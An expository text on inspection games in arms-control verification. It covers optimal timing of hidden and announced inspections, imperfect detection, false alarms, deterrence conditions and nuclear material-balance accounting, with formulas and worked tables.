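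Diamond's explicit formulas hold only when the loss is proportional to the delay, but he gives a numerical procedure for other continuous, increasing losses. An inspector with a deadline could use a loss that rises steeply around the critical time.

### Inspections that miss a violation

Now suppose an interim inspection misses an existing violation with probability β. Slipping past the inspection is then worth less to the inspectee, because the inspection might have missed the violation anyway. The balance for one inspection becomes (1 − β)q(s)(T − s) = 1. The same steps as before give a cut-off at T(1 − 1/e^(1 − β)) and a value of

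T/e^(1 − β).

To draw the date, the inspector replaces u with (1 − β)u in the earlier formula, so a less reliable inspection comes earlier. With β = 0.5, it always takes place in the first 4.7 months of the year, compared with 7.6 months for a perfect one. The final check is now the main threat to the inspectee, so the inspectee has more reason to start a violation at once, and the inspector has to look early enough to cut it short.

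For two inspections, the corresponding value is T/[e^(1 − β)(e^(1 − β) − (1 − β)²)]. This formula is a conjecture, because the proof for perfect inspections doesn't automatically apply to imperfect ones. The table uses the three detection probabilities that the IAEA commonly plans for and a perfect inspection.

| Detection probability (1 − β) | Average delay with one inspection (months) | Average delay with two inspections (months) |
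|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.3 | 5.2 |
| 0.2 | 9.8 | 8.3 |

One inspection with a 90% chance of detection shortens the delay before detection slightly more than two with a 50% chance each. At a detection probability of 20%, even two inspections take less than four months off the twelve-month delay that the full checks alone would allow.

### False alarms that reveal the inspection

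Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, add false alarms to the game with one inspection. They have in mind a plant operator who saves money by discharging waste, causing damage that grows until an inspector finds out. The inspection is "silent", meaning the operator learns of it only if the inspector raises an alarm.

If the inspector raises an alarm before any violation has begun, further investigation shows both sides that it was false. The inspectee now knows that the only interim inspection is over, so its best response is to start violating immediately. In this model, a false alarm harms neither side directly, and it harms the inspector only by revealing the date of the inspection.

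Measure time so that the period has length 1, and let H(s) be the probability that the inspection has taken place by time s, with density h(s). The inspectee is indifferent when

(1 − β)(1 − s)h(s) = 1 − αH(s).

The left side is the gain from slipping past the inspection. The right side is the cost of waiting, which is now slightly below 1. With probability αH(s), a false alarm has already occurred and the inspectee has started, so a plan to wait longer no longer costs it anything. Solving the equation gives

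H(s) = [1 − (1 − s)^(α/(1 − β))]/α

up to the cut-off 1 − (1 − α)^((1 − β)/α). The value of the game is

[α + (1 − β)(1 − α)^((1 − β + α)/α)]/(1 − β + α).

As in Diamond's game, this number is also the probability that the inspectee starts the violation immediately. As α approaches 0, the number approaches 1/e^(1 − β), its value when missed detections are the only errors.

False alarms have very little effect on the average delay. With β = 0.2 and a twelve-month period, the delay is 5.39 months without false alarms, 5.43 months with α = 0.05 and 5.55 months with α = 0.20. An inspector would therefore accept many more false alarms in exchange for a more sensitive test. Moving from α = 0.05 and β = 0.20 to α = 0.20 and β = 0.05 shortens the average delay from 5.4 to 4.8 months. This reasoning assumes that false alarms do no harm, which would not be true for a state that had to answer an unfounded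 accusation or an agency that had to withdraw one.

### Remote readings as hidden inspections

Sampling a river downstream of a plant can be a silent inspection in Rothenstein and Zamir's sense, and so can reading a sensor remotely, provided the inspectee cannot tell when the reading takes place. A visit by inspectors who arrive at the gate is not silent, even if they kept the date secret beforehand.

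That condition depends on how the sensor communicates. If it sends data only on request, and the request passes through the site's own network, the inspectee can see the request. A sensor that transmits at a constant rate avoids this problem. The inspector then examines only some of the data, and nothing on site shows which parts. In the model, an inspection takes place when the inspector examines the data, since a violation recorded in an unread file is still undetected.

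The reading must also reveal a violation that began earlier. A camera pointed at a store of containers does this if a stolen container leaves an empty space. A radiation detector at the door shows only what is passing at that moment, unless it keeps a record that the inspector can read later. Without a record, a reading is like a patrol in the smuggling game, which catches only a crossing on the same night, and Diamond's formulas do not apply.

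His schedule is also a poor choice if the secrecy fails, because one random number determines all the dates. In the example with two inspections, an inspectee that notices the first one after 2.6 months can infer that u was 0.5 and that the second will come at 7.8 months. If it starts a violation immediately, it has 5.2 months before detection. Averaged over all values of u, starting just after the first inspection gives a delay of 5.0 months. Two inspections on this schedule would keep the average delay to 2.6 months if they stayed hidden, and two evenly spaced inspections would keep the delay to at most 4 months even if their dates were announced.

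## What changes when the inspectee sees each visit or runs several sites?

When inspectors visit a site in person, the inspectee knows that one fewer visit remains and can start a violation as soon as they leave. Avenhaus and Krieger solve this version of the game. The full inventory checks, the single violation and the payoff are the same as in Diamond's model. The inspector fixes the dates of k visits at the beginning. The inspectee decides then whether to start the violation immediately and, if it waits, decides again after each visit.

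Suppose first that the inspectee knows the dates. Starting a violation in the middle of a gap between visits is then worse than starting at its beginning, because the same visits follow and the violation has less time to run. The only starting times worth considering are therefore time 0 and just after a visit. Other starting times made sense in Diamond's game because the inspectee couldn't see the inspection and, by waiting, could hope that it had passed in the meantime.

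### One visit

Let the visit take place at time t and miss an existing violation with probability β. If the inspectee starts violating at time 0, the visit ends the violation at time t with probability 1 − β, and otherwise the final check ends it at time T, so the average delay is (1 − β)t + βT. If the inspectee starts just after the visit, the delay is T − t for certain.

A later visit makes the first option better for the inspectee and the second worse, so the inspector does best to make them equal. Setting (1 − β)t + βT = T − t gives

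t = T(1 − β)/(2 − β),

and the delay is then

T/(2 − β).

A perfect visit again falls in the middle of the period, with a delay of T/2. With β = 0.5 and a twelve-month period, the visit moves forward to month 4 and the delay rises to 8 months. The same visit at mid-year would allow an average delay of 9 months if the inspectee started at once.

The inspectee has to randomise. If it always waited for the visit, the inspector could come just before the final check and leave it almost no time. Its best plan is to wait with probability (1 − β)/(2 − β) and start at once otherwise, which gives it an average time of T/(2 − β) whatever date the inspector chooses.

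Seeing the visit helps the inspectee most when visits are reliable. With one perfectly reliable visit a year, the average detection delay is 6 months if the inspectee sees the visit and 4.4 months if it is hidden. If the visit detects a violation only 20% of the time, the delays are nearly equal, at 10.0 and 9.8 months, because the inspectee has little reason to avoid it.

### Several visits

With k visits, the same reasoning applies to k + 1 possible starts, and the delay becomes

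T/(1 + k(1 − β)).

The visits are evenly spaced, and the gap before each one is (1 − β) times this delay. The gap after the last visit is longer, equal to the full delay, because the check at its end never misses.

With T = 12 months, two visits and β = 0.3, the delay is 12/2.4 = 5 months and the gaps are 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 months, so the visits fall at months 3.5 and 7.0. The table shows how long each violation lasts and the probability of each outcome.

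| Start of violation | Found at month 3.5 | Found at month 7.0 | Found at month 12 | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 3.5 months (70%) | 7.0 months (21%) | 12 months (9%) | 5.0 months |
| Just after month 3.5 | – | 3.5 months (70%) | 8.5 months (30%) | 5.0 months |
| Just after month 7.0 | – | – | 5.0 months (100%) | 5.0 months |

Visits at months 4 and 8, which divide the year into thirds, would be slightly worse because an inspectee who started at once would have 5.6 months on average.

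The number of visits and their reliability enter the formula only as the product k(1 − β). Four visits that each detect a violation with probability 0.78 therefore give about the same delay, 2.9 months, as seven with probability 0.45, so the choice between them depends on what each visit costs.

### Why the inspector can announce the dates

In this example, the inspectee's best plan is to start the violation at month 0 with probability 5/12 and just after each of the two visits with probability 7/24. Suppose the inspector postpones the first visit by a week. There is a probability of 5/12 × 0.7 = 7/24 that the violation began at month 0 and would have ended at that visit, so that it now lasts a week longer. There is also a probability of 7/24 that the violation begins just after the first visit, so that it is now a week shorter. The two effects cancel, and the same is true of the second visit.

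The inspectee can therefore secure an average delay of 5 months whatever the inspection dates are, even if the inspector hides them in advance. The inspector can hold the average to 5 months by using the dates in the table, even after publishing them. Keeping the dates secret doesn't help the inspector here, whereas in Diamond's game it cuts the delay with two perfect inspections from 4.0 to 2.6 months. The inspectee benefits from knowing that a visit has just ended, which it learns from the visit itself.

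Randomising the visit dates doesn't help either. For each of the three starts, the average delay is linear in the visit dates, so only the average date of each visit matters. An inspector who makes the first visit at month 3 or month 4 with equal probability gets the same 5-month delay as one who always comes at month 3.5.

Avenhaus and Krieger conclude that randomising visits around the best dates neither helps nor hurts the inspector, provided that the first visit always comes before the second. This holds only if the inspectee makes decisions just at time 0 and after each visit. A real inspectee can also respond to not having been visited yet, and some random plans then do much worse than a fixed date.

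Suppose an inspector has one perfect visit and makes it at month 1 or month 11 with equal probability. The average date is month 6, so the two starts in the model each give an average violation of 6 months. But an inspectee can wait until month 1 has passed and then start whether or not the visit has taken place. The violation then lasts 11 months if it has and 10 months if it hasn't, for an average of 10.5. Waiting gives the inspectee no advantage if the visit is fixed at month 6 or its date is drawn uniformly from the whole year. The uniform draw keeps the average at 6 months however long the inspectee waits.

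In this model the inspector can do without unpredictable visits, which are hard to organise and burden the operator. This is useful for practitioners, who tend to like such visits because they seem to keep a violator permanently uncertain. However, the model assumes that notice doesn't affect β. An operator with three months' warning may tidy up the records or refill a container, and if that raises β from 0.3 to 0.5, the delay in the example rises from 5 to 6 months. Short notice may be worth having for this reason, even though it has no timing advantage in the model.

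### Deadlines and fixed calendars

The case for a fixed date also depends on scoring the inspector by the average delay. Suppose instead that the inspector must find a violation within five months, and has one perfect visit in a twelve-month period. No fixed date works, because the inspectee can start at once if the visit comes after month 5, or just after the visit if it comes before month 7, and every date meets at least one of these conditions. An inspector who chooses at random between month 5 and month 7 finds the violation in time at least half the time, whenever the inspectee starts. Choosing between the two dates works better than always visiting at their average, month 6, because with a deadline the result no longer changes in proportion to the date.

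In practice, an inspector may be able to come only at the end of a month. The dates in the two-visit example then have to be averages. The inspector can make the first visit at the end of month 3 or month 4 with equal probability and the second at the end of month 7, and the delay remains 5 months. With perfect visits, any plan whose average dates are evenly spaced is optimal in the discrete model. For three visits and eleven possible month-ends, the inspector can come at the ends of months 3, 6 and 9, or choose at random from all 165 possible sets of dates. Both plans give a delay of 3 months. The formula fails only if visits are so unreliable that the ideal first date comes before the first date on the calendar.

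In discrete time, the inspector sometimes has to randomise, but only to make the average inspection date fall between the permitted dates. By contrast, Krieger proves that with one hidden inspection and at least two possible dates, no pair of fixed plans is stable. This is because the inspectee can always keep a violation undetected for at least half of the period if the inspection date is fixed, and the inspector can find the violation at the next date if its start is fixed. Restricting two hidden inspections to month-ends also lengthens the average delay before detection, from 2.57 to 2.97 months.

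The case of two month-end inspections comes from a fable that Canty and Avenhaus wrote in 1991 to explain random inspections to practitioners. An inspector has to visit a distant power reactor once a year for refuelling and three times in between, because the goal is to detect a diversion within three months. He asks the operator for permission to come on the last day of any month, then makes only two interim visits, at month-ends he picks at random. By his calculation, he still meets the goal with one fewer trip. His superiors are so pleased that they give him a second reactor to inspect.

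The average delay of 2.97 months is just within the goal, but the saving is less secure than it appears in the fable. Under the inspector's new plan, the delay exceeds three months about 34% of the time, which never happens with three perfect visits at regular intervals. The calculation also assumes that the operator decides at the beginning of the year when to start the violation and does not react to the visits. But this inspector comes in person, so the operator knows when each visit has happened. Against an operator who uses this knowledge, two visits can't bring the average below 4 months, and the inspector needs all three to reach 3.

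### Letting the inspector decide as the year goes on

So far the inspector has set every date at the beginning, while the inspectee has reacted to each visit. Avenhaus and Canty (2005), in *Playing for time*, let both sides decide in stages. At each visit, the inspector chooses the date of the next one. The inspectee may also comply throughout, and visits may raise false alarms.

Without false alarms, this flexibility does not change the delay when the inspectee violates. When n visits remain, the inspector should wait for a share (1 − β)/(1 + n(1 − β)) of the remaining time before making the next one. In the example, the first visit comes after 0.7/2.4 of twelve months, which is 3.5 months. One visit and 8.5 months then remain, and 0.7/1.7 of 8.5 months is again 3.5 months. Recalculating after an uneventful first visit therefore gives the same date for the second visit as the original schedule.

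The best date for the second of two visits is the same whether or not the first raised a false alarm, even though the inspector learns more from a false alarm than from an uneventful visit. In the model, a visit can raise a false alarm only if no violation has started, so once the parties have cleared it up, the inspector knows that the inspectee has complied so far. After an uneventful visit, the inspector may have missed a violation. The best date stays the same because the inspectee adjusts its own plan. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.3, an inspectee that has not yet started a violation starts one after the first visit with probability 0.59 if there was a false alarm and 0.495 if there wasn't. The average, weighted by how often each case occurs, is exactly 1/2, as it is without false alarms.

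The few solved cases suggest that the delay depends on whether the inspectee can react to visits, not on whether the inspector can revise the dates. With two perfect visits and four possible dates in a five-month period, an inspectee that fixes its plan in advance gets an average delay of 1.5 months, whether or not the inspector can revise the dates. An inspectee that reacts to the visits gets 1.67 months. Nobody has solved the game for an inspector that can revise the dates and an inspectee that fixes its plan in advance, except in small examples like this one.

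### One visit among many sites

A state may have several similar plants or stores that inspectors have to cover with one budget. Practitioners raised this problem, and Avenhaus and Krieger modelled it to plan inspections of European stores for spent nuclear fuel. In their model, each of N sites has a full inventory check at the beginning and end of the same period. The state starts one violation at one site and sees every visit to any site.

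With one visit and equally reliable inspections at every site, the inspector picks the site at random. A violation that has already begun is then at the visited site with probability 1/N, so the visit finds it with probability (1 − β)/N. This takes the place of 1 − β in the formula for a single site. The visit should come at T(1 − β)/(N + 1 − β), and the delay is

NT/(N + 1 − β).

One perfect visit among ten sites reduces the delay from 12 months to 10.9. The inspector has to come early, at month 1.1, because the chance of choosing the right site is so small that the inspectee will probably start at once. After that, the inspector visits no site until the end of the year.

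For k visits, the delay is

NT/(N + k(1 − β)),

and the visits are again evenly spaced, with gaps of (1 − β)/N times this delay. Avenhaus and Krieger published this as a conjecture in 2013 and have since proved it. The table applies it to ten sites over twelve months.

| Visits to the ten sites in a year | Average delay, perfect visits (months) | Average delay, β = 0.3 (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9 | 11.2 |
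| 5 | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 40 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

The delay depends only on the number of visits per site. Twenty visits to ten sites give the same 5-month delay as two visits to one site, so a state with ten sites requires ten times as many visits. Choosing sites at random doesn't let an inspector keep the delay short with only a few visits across many sites.

### Choosing the site

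The inspector can still announce the dates, but must keep the sites secret and choose each one independently of the earlier choices, so the inspector sometimes returns to the site visited last time. Suppose there are two sites and two perfect visits in a year. The visits fall at months 3 and 6, and the average delay is 6 months. If the inspector always switched sites for the second visit, the state could start a violation at the first site as soon as the inspector left, and it would last the remaining 9 months. When the second site is random, the same violation lasts 3 or 9 months with equal probability, an average of 6.

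Under its best plan, the inspectee is equally likely to use any site if it starts at the beginning of the year, but if it starts after a visit that isn't the last, it uses only the site the inspector has just left. This removes the inspector's benefit from avoiding repeat visits. Spreading the later starts over both sites would work just as well against an inspector who chose sites at random, but an inspector who never returned to the same site could then reduce the delay from 6 months to 5.25, using the dates in the example.

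If there are as many visits as sites, the inspector can visit every site once on the same date instead of selecting sites at random. That date is the one used for a single site with one visit. The average delay is the same as with random selection, and there is no choice of site to keep secret, but the inspectorate needs enough staff to inspect all the sites at once.

Sites can also differ in how easily a visit detects a violation. For a single visit, Avenhaus and Krieger find that the inspector should choose each site with a probability inversely proportional to its detection probability, so that a violation already under way is equally likely to be caught at every site. If a visit detects a violation with probability 0.9 at site A and 0.3 at site B, the inspector goes to A with probability 1/4 and to B with probability 3/4, and the chance of catching the violation is 0.225 at either site.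 The visit takes place at month 2.2, whichever site the inspector chooses, and the delay is 9.8 months. Choosing the sites with equal probability would increase the delay to 10.4 months, because the inspectee would start its violation at B.

Under the rules for the European stores, each store had to have at least a 20% chance of a visit each year. One visit a year cannot satisfy this for six or more stores. Even with two stores, the rule can conflict with the best plan. If the detection probabilities are 1 and 0.2, the inspector should visit the better-monitored store with probability only 1/6. Improving detection at the weaker store to 0.25 would raise this to 20%. Lowering detection at the better store from 1 to 0.8 would have the same effect on the visit probabilities, so the plan would comply with the rule even though the average delay would be slightly longer.

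The site models assume that a violation needs no preparation, but a state may have to commit to one site first, for example to install equipment. Avenhaus and Krieger report that this does not change the best visit date when there are two sites and one visit. They also assume that every site has its full checks on the same two dates. An inspectorate with limited staff would more naturally stagger the checks over the year, and only special cases of that arrangement have been solved.

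## How much inspection deters a violation, and what do false alarms change?

The models of detection delay assume that the inspectee will violate, but whether it does depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Avenhaus and Krieger let the inspectee gain d for every month a violation goes undetected and lose b once the inspector detects it, while compliance is worth 0. A violation that lasts x months is then worth dx − b. Because the full check at the end of the period detects any remaining violation, a violator always loses b eventually and can only hope to gain more than b before then.

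With k observed visits on the best dates, a violation lasts T/(1 + k(1 − β)) on average. The inspectee complies if that is too short to make up for the penalty:

T/(1 + k(1 − β)) < b/d.

The ratio b/d is the time a violation must stay hidden for the inspectee to break even. If this time is longer than T, the full checks deter the inspectee without any visits in between.

Suppose T is 12 months, b/d is 2.5 months and β is 0.3. Five visits leave an average delay of 12/4.5 = 2.67 months, which is slightly longer than b/d. The inspector therefore needs six visits, which reduce the delay to 12/5.2 = 2.31 months. Four would be enough if visits never missed a violation (β = 0), and eight would be needed if they missed half (β = 0.5).

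In the two-by-two game, no penalty could guarantee compliance, because an inspector who expected compliance would skip the visit to save its cost. In Avenhaus and Krieger's model, the inspector has no reason to skip a visit, because the agreement fixes the number of visits and the inspector's payoffs leave out their cost. Avenhaus and Krieger have in mind an organisation like the IAEA, whose members set its inspection budget in advance.

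Avenhaus and Krieger call an inspection system effective if it deters violations and efficient if it does so at the lowest cost. In one of their examples, a store of spent fuel has 100 seals, and the inspector must keep the average delay in detecting a violation to six months over a year. The inspections are hidden and take place at the ends of quarters. If a violation breaks one seal, the inspector can meet the target by checking 84 seals in one inspection, 50 in each of two, or 46 in each of three. A single inspection requires the fewest checks, but at five minutes a seal it takes seven hours, which may not fit into a working day.

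### Spreading a budget over several sites

*Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds* (Deutsch, Golany and colleagues, 2013) studies how an inspector divides a budget among sites, leaving out the timing of visits. Full compliance requires enough inspection at each site to make a violation there unprofitable, so the budget must cover the sum of the break-even amounts. Suppose a violator at site A gains 4 if the inspector misses the violation and loses 6 if the inspector detects it, while at site B the gain is 2 and the loss is 8. If visits make no errors, the break-even inspection probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2, and the inspector needs slightly more than 0.6 visits per period on average.

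Below that threshold, a larger budget can leave the inspector worse off. With just under 0.2 visits, the inspector inspects only A, where the inspectee always violates, and catches about 20% of violations. With just over 0.2 visits, the inspectee finds A no more attractive than B. If missed violations are equally harmful at both sites, the inspectee chooses each site half of the time. B has almost no inspection, so the inspector catches only about 10% of violations.

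### When a random date deters and a fixed one does not

Suppose an inspector has one perfect inspection in a six-month period, and b/d is again 2.5 months. If the inspectee knows the date, the best date is month 3. A violation can then last three months before it is detected, which is longer than 2.5 months, so the inspectee violates. If the inspection is hidden from the inspectee and the inspector draws its date by Diamond's rule, the average delay falls to 6/e = 2.21 months and the inspectee complies.

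This advantage exists only for values of b/d between 2.21 and 3 months. Below 2.21, a single inspection cannot deter the inspectee. Above 3, an inspection on a fixed date also deters, and the date need not be in the middle. If b/d is 3.5 months, any date between month 2.5 and month 3.5 is enough.

The comparison also assumes that the inspectee cares only about the average. Under the random plan, a violation that starts after one month has an 18% chance of lasting the remaining five, and a state that needs four months to finish a weapon might accept those odds.

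An inspector often has many plans that deter. Suppose the inspector makes one perfect hidden inspection in a year, at the end of the first, second or third quarter, with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃. A violation that starts at the beginning of the year lasts 3q₁ + 6q₂ + 9q₃ months on average. One that starts just after the first possible date lasts 9q₁ + 3q₂ + 6q₃ months. A violation that starts after the second possible date never averages more than six months. If b/d is six months, the inspectee therefore gains nothing from violating as long as

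q₃ ≤ q₁ ≤ q₂.

Always inspecting at mid-year satisfies this condition, and so does choosing all three dates with equal probability. In 1992 Kilgour named the set of plans that deter a violation the "cone of deterrence". The set shrinks as b/d falls. When b/d is 5.5 months, only one plan remains, with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 for the three dates, and below that no plan deters a violation.

### What the inspector gains by announcing a plan

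If one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, committing to inspection probabilities in advance doesn't help the inspector, because the inspector's best plan already guarantees the value of the game even against an inspectee that knows those probabilities. Commitment can help only when some outcomes are bad for both sides.

A caught violation is one such outcome, so commitment helps the inspector in Maschler's version of Dresher's game. Von Stengel simplifies some of Maschler's arguments and extends the result to several violations.

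In the earlier case of two periods and one visit, the inspectee gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 9 from a detected one, while the inspector loses 25 and 5 respectively. The inspector visits in the first period with probability 1/11, with or without commitment. Without commitment, the inspectee violates in that period with probability 5/9, and the inspector loses 13.9 on average. With commitment, the inspectee complies in the first period and violates in the second only if the inspector has already used the visit. The chance of a violation over the two periods falls from 60% to 9%, and the inspector's average loss falls to 2.3. The inspectee's average payoff is 1/11 in both cases.

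At an inspection probability of exactly 1/11, the inspectee is indifferent between violating and complying in the first period. Maschler assumed that it would then choose the action the inspector prefers. This assumption matters little, because the inspector can announce a probability slightly above 1/11, which makes compliance strictly better for the inspectee.

The inspectee has to believe the inspector's announcement that it will inspect at random. A promise alone isn't credible, because once the inspectee complies, the inspector would like to skip the visit. To make the commitment credible, Maschler imagined a roulette wheel that decides in each period whether to inspect. The inspectee can't commit in a similar way, since it can hardly announce that it will break the agreement.

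### How false alarms weaken deterrence

Both sides also want to avoid false alarms, and the chapter *Inspector Leadership* (2009) gives this as a reason to doubt models where one side's gain is the other's loss. A false alarm causes the inspectee a loss of f, for example through lost production while inspectors investigate, and the inspector loses something too.

Compliance is then no longer free. An inspectee that complies through one visit loses αf on average. An inspectee that violates before the visit avoids this cost, because an alarm would now be correct. With one observed visit at time t, starting at once is unprofitable if (1 − β)t + βT is below b/d − αf/d. Starting after the visit is unprofitable if T − t is below b/d. A suitable date exists if

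(T + αf/d)/(2 − β) < b/d.

Making the same comparison after each of k visits gives

[T + (αf/d)(k + (1 − β)k(k − 1)/2)] / [1 + k(1 − β)] < b/d,

provided that αf is small. In the earlier example with six visits, let α be 0.05 and let a false alarm cost the inspectee as much as one undetected month would bring in. The left side rises from 2.31 to 2.47 months, and six visits are still enough. If a false alarm costs twice as much, the left side is 2.63 months and the inspector needs a seventh visit.

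Adding visits helps deter violations only up to a point. An inspectee that complies through k visits expects to lose kαf to false alarms. With α = 0.05, f/d = 2 months and 25 visits a year, its expected loss would equal 2.5 months' worth of gains, as much as the penalty for a violation. It would then have nothing to lose by violating at the start of the year.

### Choosing the false-alarm probability

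So far α and β have been separate numbers, but an inspector sets both by choosing the alarm threshold. Statisticians usually fix α by convention, often at 1% or 5%. Avenhaus and Krieger instead choose α for its effect on the inspectee.

In their model of one hidden inspection, the inspectee fixes its plan in advance and complies if

T/e^(1 − β) + (αf/d) × [1 − 1/e^(1 − β)]/(1 − β) < b/d.

In the earlier six-month example with b/d = 2.5 months, suppose that f/d is 0.6 months and that a violation shifts the inspector's measurement by three standard deviations of the measurement error. With α = 1%, the inspection misses 25% of violations, the left side is 2.84 months and the inspectee violates. With α = 5%, it misses 9%, the left side is 2.43 months and the inspectee complies. The lowest value of α that deters is about 3.4%. Above about 77%, deterrence fails again because false alarms make complying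 worse for the inspectee than violating.

The inspector should choose the lowest false-alarm probability, α, that deters a violation, because false alarms harm the inspector too. It also has to commit to this α. If the inspectee is certain to comply, every alarm is false, and the inspector would prefer never to raise one. An inspectee that expects this will violate. Avenhaus and Krieger report that in related games where the inspector chooses α without announcing it, the inspectee violates with some positive probability. Announcing α and keeping to it can reduce that probability to zero.

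Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, derive the announced value for a game in which the timing of detection doesn't affect the payoffs. Here d is the whole gain from a missed violation, as in the two-by-two game. A violator averages dβ − b(1 − β) and a complying inspectee averages −αf. The inspector chooses α so that the two are equal:

(b + d)β + αf = b.

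Suppose d = 1, f = 0.5 and a violation shifts the measurement by 1.5 standard deviations. If the penalty is 9, catching 10% of violations is enough to deter them, so the inspector can set the false alarm probability α at about 0.3%. If the penalty is 1, the inspector has to catch 52% of violations and accept an α of 7.3%. A harsher penalty therefore makes false accusations against an honest inspectee less likely, as long as the inspector raises the threshold in response.

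In this game, the inspector can make several measurements and combine them. Only the overall probabilities of a false alarm and a miss matter, so Avenhaus and Okada suggest that the inspector can wait to raise an alarm until the last stage, when it has the most data. That advice would not suit an agreement where early detection matters. They also study payoffs that change with time.

Avenhaus and Krieger say that no one has yet used their procedure for choosing α in practice, because it requires knowing both sides' payoffs. It can also produce strange results. In their example where no value of α deters the inspectee, the inspector does best by setting α = 1 and raising an alarm at every inspection, which would lose any inspectorate the trust of its member states.

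### Detection before a deadline

In the delay models, the inspectee gains from every month a violation goes undetected. Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus (2001) study deterrence when the inspector must detect a violation within a critical time, in *Timely inspection and deterrence*. The agreement fixes the number of inspections at k, the inspectee violates at most once, and inspections can miss violations and raise false alarms. They solve the game in which both sides plan in advance, but only special cases of the game in which the inspectee can react to what it learns.

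A simplified version shows what deterrence requires when inspections are hidden. Divide the year into n periods, each as long as the critical time, and let an inspection catch a violation only in the same period. The inspector picks k periods at random, so the chance of an inspection in any given period is k/n. A violation in an inspected period brings the inspectee dβ − b(1 − β) on average and spares it one possible false alarm. In any other period it brings d. The inspectee complies if

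k/n > d/[(b + d)(1 − β) − αf].

Without errors, the right side is the break-even probability d/(b + d) from the two-by-two game. With a critical time of one month, d = 1, f = 0.5, α = 0.05 and β = 0.3, the inspector needs two inspections a year if the penalty b is 9, and nine a year if b is 1. Missed violations raise the required inspection rate by more than 40%, while false alarms hardly change it.

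Secrecy matters more here than in the delay models. As in Dresher's game, an inspectee that sees the visits can wait until they run out and then violate, however harsh the penalty. In the delay model, six observed visits deterred the inspectee completely because the final full check would still lead to a penalty for a violation.

### If nobody can measure the penalty

All these conditions depend on the political payoffs b and d, which are hard to establish. In the delay model without false alarms, only the ratio b/d matters, but the number of visits required is sensitive to it. With T = 12 months and β = 0.3, the inspector needs 13 visits if b/d is 1.25 months, six if it is 2.5 months and three if it is 5 months.

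Avenhaus and Krieger reply that the inspector can choose a good schedule without knowing the ratio. The schedule that minimises the longest average delay an inspectee can achieve depends only on T, k and β. If any schedule with the same number of inspections deters the inspectee, this one does too, because every other schedule gives the inspectee an opportunity at least as good. In the quarterly example, the plan with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 belongs to the cone of deterrence whenever the cone contains any plan.

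This is a good way to decide when to inspect, but it leaves open how many inspections to pay for. Avenhaus and Krieger note that in IAEA practice, the international community agrees on the frequency of inspections and provides the budget. The agency can then use the models to decide how to use that budget, but not to determine whether it is large enough to deter anyone.

False alarms weaken the reply because the best inspection dates then also depend on f/d. With two or more observed visits, the formula for a determined violator can even put the first visit before the period starts if b/d is high. The inspector then needs a different schedule for an inspectee it can deter, and has to know which kind of inspectee it faces.

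The payoffs may also not have the form that the delay model assumes. A state that wants a weapon may gain little from the first months of diversion and a great deal from the last. The penalty may also shrink if other states are more cautious about punishing a government that already has a bomb. Either effect would make long violations more attractive than the model implies.

Deutsch and colleagues cite a study by Haphuriwat and others, which found that deterrence is likely to require inspecting everything unless the inspector can retaliate severely. Partial inspection could deter violations in theory but might not in practice.

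For one state, assuming a value for b/d is equivalent to setting a required detection probability, which is a technical target. An inspectorate that covers many states needs different targets for states with different incentives. When IAEA administrators tried to use a single technical target anyway, the statistician Carl Bennett remarked that they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem". In the example above, giving every state six visits would be twice as many as needed to deter a state with b/d = 5 months, and less than half as many as needed for one with b/d = 1.25 months.

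## How does nuclear accounting decide whether material is missing?

A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel in acid and separates out the plutonium. Inspectors have to measure plutonium in a solution or a powder because they can't count it as they would fuel rods. A full inventory check therefore reveals a theft only if the theft is large compared with the measurement error.

### The material balance

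At the end of an accounting period, the operator measures the stock and compares it with the amount the books say should be there. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,950 kg and finds 310 kg at the end, its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 40 kg.

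In a facility that handles only countable items, such as fuel assemblies, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other figure is a sign of a bookkeeping mistake or a missing item. In a plant that handles material in bulk, the IAEA expects some MUF even when nobody has taken anything. MUF can also be negative, which means the plant seems to have gained material.

The standard deviation of MUF, σ, measures how far MUF typically is from zero when nothing is missing. Inspectors calculate it from the errors in the four terms, and the result depends heavily on the kind of error. Suppose the 8,000 kg arrive in 400 batches of 20 kg, and each measurement has a random error of 1%, or 0.2 kg. The errors partly cancel, so the total is uncertain by 0.2 × √400 = 4 kg. If the 1% is instead a systematic error from a wrongly calibrated tank, every batch is off in the same direction and the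 total is off by 80 kg. Repeating the measurements would not reduce this systematic error, though it would reduce the random one.

The IAEA publishes the standard deviation it expects when a plant closes its material balance. As a percentage of the amount of material, the standard deviation is 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel and 1% for plutonium reprocessing. It is higher for scrap (4%) and waste (25%), which are much harder to measure. These values are based on operating experience from the 1970s.

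### How large a loss can the test detect?

Assume measurement errors follow a normal distribution. MUF averages zero if nothing is missing and M if the inspectee has removed an amount M, with the same σ in both cases. The inspector raises an alarm when MUF exceeds a threshold of zσ, where z depends on the false-alarm probability α. The value of z is 1.645 for α = 5% and 2.326 for α = 1%.

After a loss of M, the threshold lies zσ − M above the new average. The probability that MUF exceeds it is

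1 − β = Φ(M/σ − z),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For 95% detection, M/σ − z has to equal 1.645. With α = 5%, the loss must therefore be at least (1.645 + 1.645)σ, or about 3.3σ. With α = 1%, it must be about 4σ.

A plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with a 1% error has a σ of 80 kg. The table shows how likely its annual balance is to reveal losses of different sizes.

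| Loss (kg) | M/σ | Detection probability, α = 5% | Detection probability, α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1 | 6% | 1% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 13% | 3% |
| 80 | 1.0 | 26% | 9% |
| 160 | 2.0 | 64% | 37% |
| 263 | 3.3 | 95% | 83% |
| 318 | 4.0 | 99% | 95% |

The test raises an alarm 6% of the time when 8 kg, one significant quantity, is missing and 5% of the time when nothing is missing, so it is almost useless for detecting a loss of this size.

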